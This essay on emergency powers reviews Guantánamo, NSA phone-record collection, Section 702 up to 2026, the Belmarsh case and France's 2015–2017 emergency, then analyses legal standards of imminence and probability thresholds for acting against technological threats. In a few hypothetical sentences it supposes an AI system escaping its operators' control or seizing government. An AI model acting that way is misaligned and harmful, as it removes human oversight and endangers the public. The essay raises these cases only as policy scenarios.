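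Defenders argue that detention kept dangerous men out of action. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has judged that about 17% of released prisoners returned to terrorist or insurgent activity, and it suspects another 14% of doing so. These figures partly support the defenders' argument, since some of the men were plainly dangerous. But the government had no evidence of a return to violence for about two-thirds of the men it released, many of whom had spent years in custody.

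The Guantánamo Bay detention camp has worked badly as a way of punishing the guilty. Its military commissions have produced only about a dozen convictions, several of which were overturned on appeal, while ordinary federal courts convicted hundreds of people of terrorism offences over the same period. The men accused of planning the attacks of 11 September had still not stood trial in 2025. Presidents of both parties transferred most of the prisoners out of the camp, and President Obama tried and failed to close it. Fifteen prisoners remained in January 2025.

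### Phone records and section 215

In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance authorised the programme under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which allowed the government to obtain business records only if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because investigators could not know in advance which ones they would need.

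According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA kept the records for five years in a database that trained analysts could search for counterterrorism purposes. An analyst would start with a number suspected of a terrorist link and look at its contacts, then at their contacts, and then at the contacts of those. In 2012 the agency used about 300 starting numbers, while the database held records on most of the country. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order.

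The board is an independent agency in the executive branch that checks whether counterterrorism work respects civil liberties, as its chairman explained in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). It received classified briefings and could ask the agencies for their best cases. Its report of 23 January 2014, quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, concluded that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation" in section 215 and had shown only limited value. The board had not found "a single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover a previously unknown plot or stop an attack.

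The closest thing to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without the database. It accepted that the records had sometimes given investigators extra leads on people they already knew about, or had shown that a foreign plot had no American connection. A separate review group that President Obama appointed similarly found that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information in time with ordinary, targeted orders.

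The board recommended ending the programme, but two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, published dissents (listed with the report on freegovinfo.info). Brand argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because a tool that had not yet proved its worth might do so in a future attack. A programme can be worth keeping through years when it foils no plots, but after more than a decade of collection one would expect at least a few minor successes.

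Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and the NSA stopped that November. Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those linked to particular suspects. The NSA shut this program down in early 2019. The board later reported that it had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

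### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a better example for defenders of these powers. Congress passed it in 2008, after investigations of the attacks exposed a gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. It lets intelligence agencies obtain from American companies the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, even when there is no emergency. The surveillance court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose the targets.

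The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets under Section 702 of FISA in 2025. It also collects the messages Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search the results for a particular American without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than fifty reforms, but critics still want a warrant requirement.

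According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has given Section 702 an expiry date from the beginning. It renewed the law each time for eighteen years, but did not do so in June 2026. Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, as Sledge recounts in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). An extension that needed two-thirds of the House failed by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. Nineteen Republicans opposed it, including Thomas Massie, who demanded a warrant rule in return for Republican votes, according to DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026).

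The law expired the next day, but the surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. After that date, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Before the lapse, two Republican Senate committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

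In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the arrival of the new Congress, whose Democratic majority would probably reform it. More than 25 civil-liberties groups objected to passing it without a proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the law.

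### Britain and the Belmarsh judgment

After the attacks, the British government did not want to prosecute a small number of foreigners it suspected of terrorism, often because the evidence was secret or would not stand up in court. It could not deport them either, because they might face torture at home and the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1996 that the ban on such removals had no exceptions. Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the Home Secretary certify such people as suspected international terrorists and detain them without charge for as long as they could not be deported. To make this lawful, Britain derogated from the right to liberty. The bill became law 32 days after it was introduced.

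The Home Secretary certified seventeen people, and most of them went to Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. They could appeal to a special commission, which heard some of the evidence in their absence. Any of them could get out of prison at once by agreeing to leave the country, and two did.

Nine of the detainees took their case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Nine judges heard the appeal instead of the usual five, and on 16 December 2004 they ruled for the detainees by eight to one. Most of the majority accepted the government's judgement that there was a public emergency but objected to the measure itself. Lord Hoffmann did not accept that there was such an emergency.

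Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, began by noting that the threat did not come only from foreigners. The government's own evidence was that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan in the previous five years, and an official review had heard that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities were British. Bingham could not see why the country needed to detain foreign suspects indefinitely if it could manage the danger from British ones without doing so. The government's willingness to let the detainees leave for France weakened its case further, because they could continue plotting there, and this was hard to reconcile with a real belief that they were planning mass murder.

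The government replied that foreigners have no right to stay in Britain, so treating them differently was normal immigration practice. The judges rejected this argument because the detainees could not be removed, which put them in the same position as British suspects as far as security was concerned. Part 4 was therefore disproportionate and discriminatory. It imposed a burden on an unpopular minority that the majority had not been willing to bear, and it did not address a large part of the threat.

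British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the detainees stayed in prison for three more months. In March 2005 Parliament replaced Part 4 with control orders, which also applied to British citizens. The orders imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. Ministers used them on 52 people before a milder system replaced them in early 2012. The European Court of Human Rights largely agreed with the Lords in 2009.

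The London bombings of 7 July 2005 supported Bingham's reasoning. Four suicide bombers killed 52 people. Three of the four were British-born, and Part 4 could not have been used to detain those three even if it had still been in force.

### France, 2015–2017

The French law of 1955 allows a state of emergency when there is imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity. The government can declare one for twelve days, and parliament must approve any extension. In November 2015 the National Assembly voted for an extension by 551 to 6. The emergency let prefects, the state's local representatives, order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's approval. The interior minister could put people under house arrest if there were serious reasons to think they threatened public security. The minister could also require them to stay indoors for up to twelve hours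 a day and report to the police three times a day.

By December 2016 the National Assembly's law committee had counted almost 4,300 searches and more than 400 people under house arrest. The searches turned up about 600 weapons and evidence of many ordinary crimes, often involving drugs. They led to 61 terrorism-related criminal proceedings. Only 20 of these, fewer than one for every 200 searches, were for taking part in a terrorist conspiracy. Most of the rest were for publicly condoning terrorism.

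The police carried out most of the searches in the first three months. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency had some effect at first, but that the effect faded quickly as surprise wore off. Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. They put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate conference of 2015. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued by May 2017 that barred individuals from protests, 574 of them concerning demonstrations against a labour law reform.

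President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament instead extended the emergency repeatedly, until 1 November 2017. The episode shows how hard it is for a politician to give up such powers. It also shows their limits, because the emergency had already been in force for eight months and did not prevent the attack.

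France ended its state of emergency by moving the main emergency powers into ordinary law. A statute of 30 October 2017 replaced house arrest with an order to stay within a given area, usually a town, and report to the police up to once a day. Searches now needed a judge's approval. Prefects could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. These powers were milder than the originals and could be used only against terrorism. Parliament first set them to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021. French officials can now restrict a person's movements without a criminal charge or a state of emergency.

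### Did the powers work?

There is little rigorous research on whether counterterrorism policies work. When the criminologists Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley looked for evaluations in 2006, they found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism but only seven studies sound enough to show whether a policy worked. Governments everywhere adopted the measures quickly and at the same time, so researchers had nothing to compare them with.

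Defenders of these powers can fairly argue that a lack of evidence does not prove failure. People who are frightened off a plot do not announce it, and nobody can know what a prisoner would have done if free. Agencies may also have good reasons to keep their successes secret. Al-Qaeda never repeated an attack on the scale of 11 September in the United States, and French officials said that the authorities had foiled more than thirty planned attacks during the two years of emergency.

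The absence of another attack on the scale of 11 September is limited evidence that the new powers worked. No terrorist attack before 2001 had killed nearly as many people, so a long gap afterwards would not be surprising even if the powers had no effect. Governments also made many other changes at the same time, airlines locked their cockpit doors, and passengers learned to fight back. The last two changes restricted civil liberties very little.

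The defenders' reply is more convincing for measures meant to deter, which leave few traces, than for investigations, which leave files, arrests and witnesses. The phone-records programme was a secret investigative tool, and it is hard to see how it could have deterred people who had never heard of it. The oversight board could read the programme's files and found almost no evidence that it had worked, which counts heavily against it.

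The same board used the same methods to review section 702 a few months later and came to a different conclusion. It found about thirty cases in which the surveillance had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA was watching an al-Qaeda email account in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi wrote from Colorado asking for help with a bomb recipe. The FBI stopped his plan to attack the New York subway. The House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Reauthorization* (2023), a report by its Republican majority, calls section 702 "one of the most effective tools" the agencies have. Officials say that it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. This figure is evidence that the agencies rely on the programme, but not of how many attacks they prevented or whether they needed to search for Americans without a warrant.

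In 2014, Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, reviewed the cases of 225 people charged with or otherwise linked to jihadist terrorism in the United States. Bulk phone records prompted at most 1.8% of the investigations, and surveillance under section 702 prompted 4.4%. Informants, tips from families and communities, and ordinary police work accounted for far more. The count would miss some secret successes, but the gap is large. Overall, the evidence favours powers aimed at particular suspects over those that covered whole populations, and the targeted powers also restricted liberty less.

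### What carries over to technological threats

The record supports the claim that legislatures can create sweeping powers within days or weeks of a national shock, but building the means to use them took longer. In November 2001, Congress voted to put airport security under federal control. The new agency needed a year to hire and deploy its screeners, even though metal detectors and people who could operate them already existed. Setting up monitoring of AI chips would probably take longer, because some of the equipment would be new.

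A more serious difference is that the attack came before the new powers. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998, killing more than 200 people, and a US warship in 2000. The president's intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001 was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". None of this produced anything like the PATRIOT Act. The case shows that societies escalate after a catastrophe, but the argument for waiting requires them to escalate on a warning. The United States could learn this way because its government and economy still worked after 11 September. A society might not get a second attempt after an engineered pandemic.

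Governments have sometimes acted on a warning, before anyone was harmed. In August 2006, British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and airports banned liquids from hand luggage within hours. But the police had suspects, bomb ingredients and surveillance recordings, and the ban did little more than inconvenience travellers. Evidence that a new AI model might be dangerous would probably be harder to interpret, and switching the model off could cost its owner billions.

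The enemy after 2001 was also a group of people, who had to travel, raise money and talk to each other. Investigators could detect these activities, and imprisoning the people involved stopped them. The same methods could work against someone trying to make a pathogen. They would do little about a virus that was already spreading or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, since neither can be arrested or deterred by prison. Governments would instead need powers over laboratories, data centres and companies. Inspecting a data centre intrudes on far fewer lives than searching 4,300 homes, so some technological emergencies might restrict liberty less than the war on terror did, as long as the danger stayed in a few large sites.

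Bingham's reasoning about foreign suspects applies to technology, even where discrimination law does not. A president who used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against a foreign AI developer but not against an equally dangerous American one would have to explain why the country could tolerate the American developer but not the foreign one.

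## What "clear" and "imminent" mean

The wait-and-escalate argument is that extreme measures should be held back until a threat is both clear and imminent. A threat is clear when the evidence for it is strong, and imminent when the harm is near. A threat can be one without the other. The threat from bin Laden was imminent but not clear when President Bush received the briefing on him in August 2001. The attacks were five weeks away, but the briefing gave no date and described no specific plan. Geologists have strong evidence that a great earthquake will again strike the Pacific coast of North America, so that threat is clear, but it may not be imminent because the earthquake could be centuries away.

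Lawyers have written far more about how near a threat must be than about how strong the evidence for it must be. Their tests come from disputes over war, free speech and detention, and none was designed for technological threats.

### The *Caroline*

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply them. On the night of the 29th, a British force crossed to the American side, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The American secretary of state demanded an explanation for the "outrage". The Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that the British minister in Washington replied that the boat was piratical and that destroying it had been self-defence.

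Daniel Webster, a later secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and claimed to have met it. The Nuremberg tribunal used the same words in 1946 when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defence.

Webster's test governs force between states, so it does not bind a government dealing with its own citizens or companies. Writers on emergencies still refer to it, partly because it covers both time ("no moment for deliberation") and alternatives ("no choice of means"). A state can run out of alternatives while it still has plenty of time to deliberate.

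### Clear and present danger

In 1917 Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, helped produce 15,000 leaflets against conscription. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, said the question was whether the words would "create a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. The evil did not have to be grave enough to endanger the country; it was sufficient that the leaflets might hinder recruiting. Later that year Holmes began using the test to protect speakers, and in a dissent he required that the danger come about "forthwith".

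The test was harder to apply to the Communist Party. In 1948 the government charged the party's leaders with conspiring to teach and advocate its violent overthrow, but did not accuse them of any violence. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, few if any American communists were calling for violence soon, so the danger was hardly "present". Learned Hand, the appeals judge, asked how long a government that had discovered such a conspiracy must wait (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Dennis v. United States*). He answered that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. The Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) adopted this formula.

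In symbols, a restriction is justified when

P × G > C

where P is the probability of the evil, G is its gravity and C is the cost of the restriction to free speech. The formula has no term for time. A revolution in twenty years counts as much as one next week, if the two are equally bad and equally likely. A large enough G also makes up for a very small P, so a sufficiently terrible danger could justify restrictions on thin evidence. Both features matter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, where G may be enormous and P is often a guess.

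Teaching American History's *Dennis v. United States* notes that Chief Justice Vinson, who wrote the leading opinion, did not apply the discount consistently. He held that Congress could prevent even an attempted revolt that was "doomed from the outset", and rejected probability of success as the criterion. He relied instead on the party's discipline and on international tensions. He argued that once the conditions for a revolt existed, the government need not wait for something to set it off.

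Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but did not trust judges to forecast the danger. They would have to predict how well communist propaganda would work, when the party would strike and how quickly the government would decay. Jackson thought their predictions would follow their own political leanings. He wanted to reserve Holmes's test for street-corner speeches and pamphlets, because applying it to an organised conspiracy would let the government move only when it was "too late". His main example was Czechoslovakia, where the communists had taken power in 1948 almost without bloodshed, through the police, the unions and the printing works.

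Justice Douglas, dissenting, saw no evidence that American communists had any such strength, and called them "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". The party dwindled in the 1950s and never attempted a revolt. It was already unpopular, so the case looks more like a false alarm than a threat averted, though defenders of *Dennis* could credit the prosecutions for both outcomes.

Holmes's test remained the standard for fifty years, until *Brandenburg v. Ohio* replaced it in 1969 (Keene, in *Schenck v. United States*). The Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. Under *Brandenburg*, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the words are aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it. The lawless action must now be both likely and imminent, and the gravity of the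 harm can no longer make up for the lack of either.

*Brandenburg* is a good rule for speech because other people can answer a speaker before anyone acts on the words, but it would be unsuitable for a laboratory because argument can't stop a virus from spreading.

### A threat to the life of the nation

The European legal test for a public emergency developed in cases about detention. *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961) defined such an emergency as a crisis that threatens the organised life of the community. Ireland had detained a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial for five months in 1957. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, even though public institutions were still working more or less normally, because a secret army was using violence, it operated across the border with Northern Ireland, and its attacks were increasing.

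The European Commission of Human Rights was stricter with Greece. Army officers had seized power there in 1967, claiming they were preventing a communist takeover. In the *Greek* case of 1969, the Commission found no emergency. It required that the danger be actual or imminent, that it threaten the community's organised life, and that normal measures be plainly inadequate to meet it.

The Siracusa Principles, guidance that experts drafted in 1985 on the parallel UN treaty, add that a government may not act on "an apprehension of potential danger".

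The judges in the Belmarsh case, the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), had these precedents before them. The detainees argued that no attack was imminent, and they could quote ministers' statements to Parliament that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat. The Attorney General replied that an attack was imminent if a group with the proven ability and will to carry it out might strike at any time without warning.

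Lord Hope, who was in the majority, agreed that there was an emergency but did not agree that an attack was imminent. He considered the existing threat one kind of emergency and an imminent attack another. But he recognized that if attacks come without warning, there may never be a stage at which anyone can call them imminent.

Lord Hoffmann accepted that there was credible evidence of plots but denied that they threatened the life of the nation, which he took to mean its institutions and values, not just the lives of its people. The Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened to end British self-government. Terrorists could kill many people, he wrote, but "there is no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda". Hoffmann concluded that the real threat to the nation's life "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

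Lord Bingham admitted that Hoffmann's opinion had strengthened his misgivings, but gave three reasons for accepting the government's view. First, the tribunal that had seen the secret evidence had made no legal error. Second, the European Court had accepted that Ireland faced an emergency in 1957, and Britain after 11 September was in much more danger. Third, predicting what terrorists might do was a political judgement, and it would have been irresponsible not to err "on the side of safety".

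These reasons rest on precedent and respect for elected government, and do not show that Hoffmann was wrong about what "the life of the nation" means. The European Court of Human Rights addressed that point in 2009, in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It had previously accepted emergencies that threatened state institutions less than Hoffmann required. It also agreed with the Attorney General that an attack that might come at any time could count as imminent.

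In his dissent, Hoffmann considers how grave a threat is, as well as how strong the evidence is and how soon the harm would come. An engineered plague that killed a fifth of the population would probably meet his standard, as would an AI system that took control of the government. A cyberattack that killed several thousand people would not, even if everyone knew it would happen the next day.

### Near in time, or the last chance to act

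Legal theorists disagree about why it should matter how soon a harm will happen. Some think imminence is only a proxy for necessity. In 1984, Paul Robinson, an American criminal lawyer, gave the example of a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. The prisoner could kill the kidnapper and escape on any morning when the kidnapper brings food. If the prisoner had to wait until the kidnapper was about to kill him, escape might be impossible. On this view, a harm should count as imminent when the last good chance to prevent it is about to pass.

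Lead time, the delay between a decision and its effect, then matters as much as the date of the harm:

latest time to decide = time until the harm − lead time

If a danger is five years away and the measure against it takes four years to work, the government has one year to decide. If the measure works overnight, the government can wait almost the full five years.

In *Defending Imminence* (2004), the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan defended the traditional requirement that a threat be imminent. She argued that imminence separates a person who has begun an attack from one who only might. Without the requirement, people could use force against anyone they had reason to fear, including someone who would later have changed their mind. This is a strong argument for the requirement when the danger comes from people who can still choose, but a weak one when it comes from a virus. AI is a mixed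 case, because a company can decide not to release a model, even if the model would be hard to stop once released.

Nearness in time is also a more practical test, because evidence usually improves as a harm approaches and outsiders can often check it, as they can when an army gathers at a border. A claim that the last chance to prevent a harm is passing is much harder to check, and an official who wants to act can nearly always make it.

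The United States relied on the last-chance reading in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. The strategy noted that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations, such as the mobilisation of armies. It argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would not prepare so openly, so the country should "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and be ready to act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

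Critics replied that this removed the distinction between pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, and preventive war, against one that might happen someday. In 2004 a UN panel of senior statesmen accepted that a state could act alone against an imminent attack. The panel said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council, because if one country could attack based on its own forecast, every other country could too.

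By then the United States had invaded Iraq, and inspectors had found no stockpiles of the weapons it had feared. The worst mistake was about whether the threat was clear. Iraq did not have the weapons, so the threat was unfounded whether the Bush administration measured imminence by time or by the last chance to act. Still, the looser last-chance reading let the administration act without evidence that Iraq was preparing an attack, and requiring that evidence might have exposed the mistake.

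The Justice Department also adopted the looser reading in a 2011 paper on killing American citizens abroad who were senior al-Qaeda leaders. The paper said a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, considered what makes a peril "imminent" in a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build them, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared for its wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. It argued that necessity excused it from the treaty. That defence requires a "grave and imminent peril", and the Court ruled that uncertainty about the ecological effects was not enough. But it said a distant peril might count as imminent once the harm was shown to be "certain and inevitable".

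The Court therefore accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain. This avoids the worst feature of the Dennis formula, which lets the severity of a threat make up for its low probability. But the standard is very hard to meet, because few forecasts about technology will be certain. Hungary's claim also failed because it had alternatives, such as treating the river water, although that would have cost more.

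### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer set the most demanding standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill for the rare case in which a state may break even the rule against deliberately killing innocent people. The danger must be both very near and of an extreme kind, such as the enslavement or destruction of a people. Neither condition is enough alone, because soldiers face near dangers in every battle, and a terrible but remote danger leaves time to find a better way.

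Walzer applied this to the British bombing of German cities. He argued that it might have been defensible in 1940 and 1941, when Britain had no strong ally and no other way to strike at Germany, and a Nazi victory seemed close. It was no longer defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting and a British defeat had become unlikely. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that point.

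Walzer was more permissive about striking an enemy army first. He required an intention to do harm, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met these conditions when it attacked Egypt in June 1967, but that the United States did not meet them over Iraq, because nobody expected an Iraqi attack soon. So Walzer accepted something close to the last-chance reading for a first strike on soldiers, but he accepted the deliberate bombing of civilians only when the danger was truly near.

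One could treat emergency powers the same way, applying the last-chance reading of "imminent" to inspections and a stricter test to detention without trial. The philosopher Tony Coady objects that any group that believes its survival is at stake, including terrorists, could claim a supreme emergency. The same problem would arise if a government sincerely believed an AI company was about to end civilisation and nobody outside the government could check the evidence.

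### Four test cases

The two readings of imminence lead to the same conclusion about many dangers. They differ most when the harm is far off or its date is unknown.

| Case | Is the evidence clear? | Is the harm near in time? | Is the last chance near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid due in 30 years | Yes, once astronomers have tracked it well | No | Not yet, but years before impact |
| An epidemic doubling weekly, with few deaths so far | Yes for its growth, less so for its deadliness | Yes | Yes, and it may pass within weeks |
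| A stolen dangerous AI model, not yet used | Yes for the theft, no for the thief's plans | Nobody knows | Yes, unless it has already passed |
| An AI capability forecast but not observed | Usually not | Usually not | Possibly |

Suppose astronomers are sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth in thirty years. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second now would move it about 9,500 kilometres by then, on a simple straight-line calculation. That is more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres, so it may be enough to make the asteroid miss. The same push a year before impact would move it only about 300 kilometres. If a mission takes ten years to build and fly, and must arrive at least ten years before impact, the last chance to approve it comes ten years from now. Someone who measured imminence by the time left before impact would say then that the danger was still twenty years away,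 and would miss the last chance to prevent it.

Governments would still have little reason to use emergency powers. Ten years is plenty of time for legislatures to debate a budget and pass ordinary laws, and building a spacecraft does not require detaining anyone. Even when a government really has only one last chance to act, it needs emergency powers only if ordinary law is too slow or too weak for it to take that chance.

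If an epidemic has infected 1,000 people so far and the number doubles every week, about 4 million people will have caught the disease in twelve weeks, unless something slows it. Death counts understate the spread. If people die about three weeks after infection, today's deaths reflect an outbreak one-eighth of its present size. Both readings of "imminent" support acting now, but the last-chance reading better explains the urgency, because a measure that takes two weeks to start will face four times as many infections as there are today. The last chance also depends on the measure, since officials lose the option of tracing every contact long before they lose the option of closing schools.

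The evidence on deadliness is the weak point, because doctors tend to find the sickest patients first. Early figures can therefore make a disease look more lethal than it is. This is a reason to prefer measures that officials can quickly reverse if later figures show the disease is less deadly.

Lord Hope's difficulty applies almost exactly to the case of the stolen model. The thief might use the model tonight, next year or never, and nobody outside would see any preparation. If "imminent" strictly means near in time, the threat might not count as imminent until the attack began. Under the Attorney General's argument in the Belmarsh case, the threat would be imminent at once, provided the thief had shown the ability and the will to use the model. A hostile group that had already carried out attacks would meet that condition more easily than an unknown hacker.

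A stolen model can be copied quickly, so the last chance to recover the only copy may pass within hours. After that, seizing the thief's computers no longer removes the danger, and the government cannot justify the seizure as a way to get the model back. It may still have a last chance to take other measures, such as warning hospitals to protect their systems. Reading "imminent" as the last chance to act is the better guide here, partly because it also shows which measures have become useless.

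Suppose researchers predict that the next generation of AI models will be able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, but no model has yet done so in a test. Measured by time, the harm is not imminent. A supporter of the last-chance reading might answer that the time to act is before a developer trains the model, because the weights could leak as soon as they exist. That could be true, but the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently alarming forecast, as it did when American courts judged the Communist Party.

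This case therefore depends on how clear the threat is. Under the International Court of Justice's approach, an untested prediction would be a mere apprehension, however grave the predicted harm. A prediction based on steady results from several generations of models deserves more weight than one based on theory alone, though it would still not be certain. A government that takes such a forecast seriously could begin by requiring developers to test for the capability during training. The tests would restrict very few people and would give officials firmer evidence than a forecast before anyone proposed a shutdown.

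## How probable a threat must be before acting

A government deciding whether to use an emergency power can make two mistakes. It can restrict people's liberty in response to a false alarm, or it can fail to act against a real threat. How probable the threat must be before the government acts depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure what is wrong with a patient. They may treat for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

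### The basic rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the threat is real
- L, the loss if it is real and nobody acts
- e, the share of that loss the measure would avert
- C, the cost of the measure, including its cost to liberty

On average, acting averts a loss of p × e × L. A government should therefore act when

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold probability, p*:

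p* = C / (eL)

Suppose a measure would do 1 unit of harm, the threat would do 20, and the measure would prevent half of the threat's harm. The threshold for acting is then a threat probability of 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%.

This is the *Dennis* formula with e added. The addition matters because frightened governments often adopt measures that do little. If the measure in the example averted only 5% of the loss, the government would have to be certain of the threat just for the measure to do as much good as harm.

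Weather forecasters have used a simpler version since the 1970s, which assumes that protection works perfectly. A road crew should treat a road against ice when the probability of ice is at least the cost of treatment divided by the loss that ice would cause, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) sets out.

In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) added a weight for how heavily a patient counts the harms of treatment against the harms of disease. A similar weight can be applied to lost liberty. Someone who counted lost liberty twice as heavily as the government did would put the threshold in the example at 20%, and could therefore disagree with the government about whether to act even if they agreed on every fact about the threat.

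Engineers face the same problem when deciding whether to close a bridge. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the risk threshold for issuing a warning depends heavily on the costs assigned to a collapse and to traffic delays. A collapse usually costs far more, so the model issues warnings while the risk is still fairly low.

### Base rates and false alarms

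Suppose 1% of cases are real threats, and a warning system catches 90% of them but gives a false alarm in 5% of other cases. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real threats. The system sounds reliable, though, and many people would guess that an alarm probably means a real threat.

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are real threats, and the system catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 cases produce 495 false alarms. Of the 585 total alarms, 90 are real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real threat is about 15%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the government should act on an alarm.

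Adding up the costs over all 10,000 cases shows how much the system is worth:

| Policy | Cost of measures | Loss from threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always act | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 585 | 1,100 | 1,685 |
| Act on real threats only (perfect foresight) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Perfect foresight would save 900 compared with never acting. The warning system saves 315, about a third of that.

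When real threats are rare, reducing false alarms raises the probability that an alarm is real more than catching additional threats does. If the system caught every real threat, that probability would rise only from 15% to 17%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%. Nobody can directly measure the 90% detection rate for a threat that has never occurred, although exercises with simulated attacks might give a rough idea.

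*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a model of when intelligence analysts should alert a leader, avoids the problem by assuming that a crisis will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. That would be a poor assumption for a technology that might never become dangerous, because it ignores the possibility of imposing restrictions needlessly.

A measure that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but a milder measure may be better still. Suppose the measure in the example is a shutdown, and that an inspection would cost 0.3 and avert 40% of the loss. After an alarm, the shutdown has an expected net benefit of 0.54 and the inspection 0.93, so the government should inspect.

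### When the power might become permanent

Now suppose the power has a 30% chance of becoming permanent instead of ending with the emergency, which would bring a further cost of 5. The expected cost rises by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to 2.5, and the threshold rises to 25%. An alarm still means only a 15% chance of a real threat, so the government should no longer act on one. If it acted on every alarm, the total cost for the 10,000 cases would be about 2,560, which is worse than never acting.

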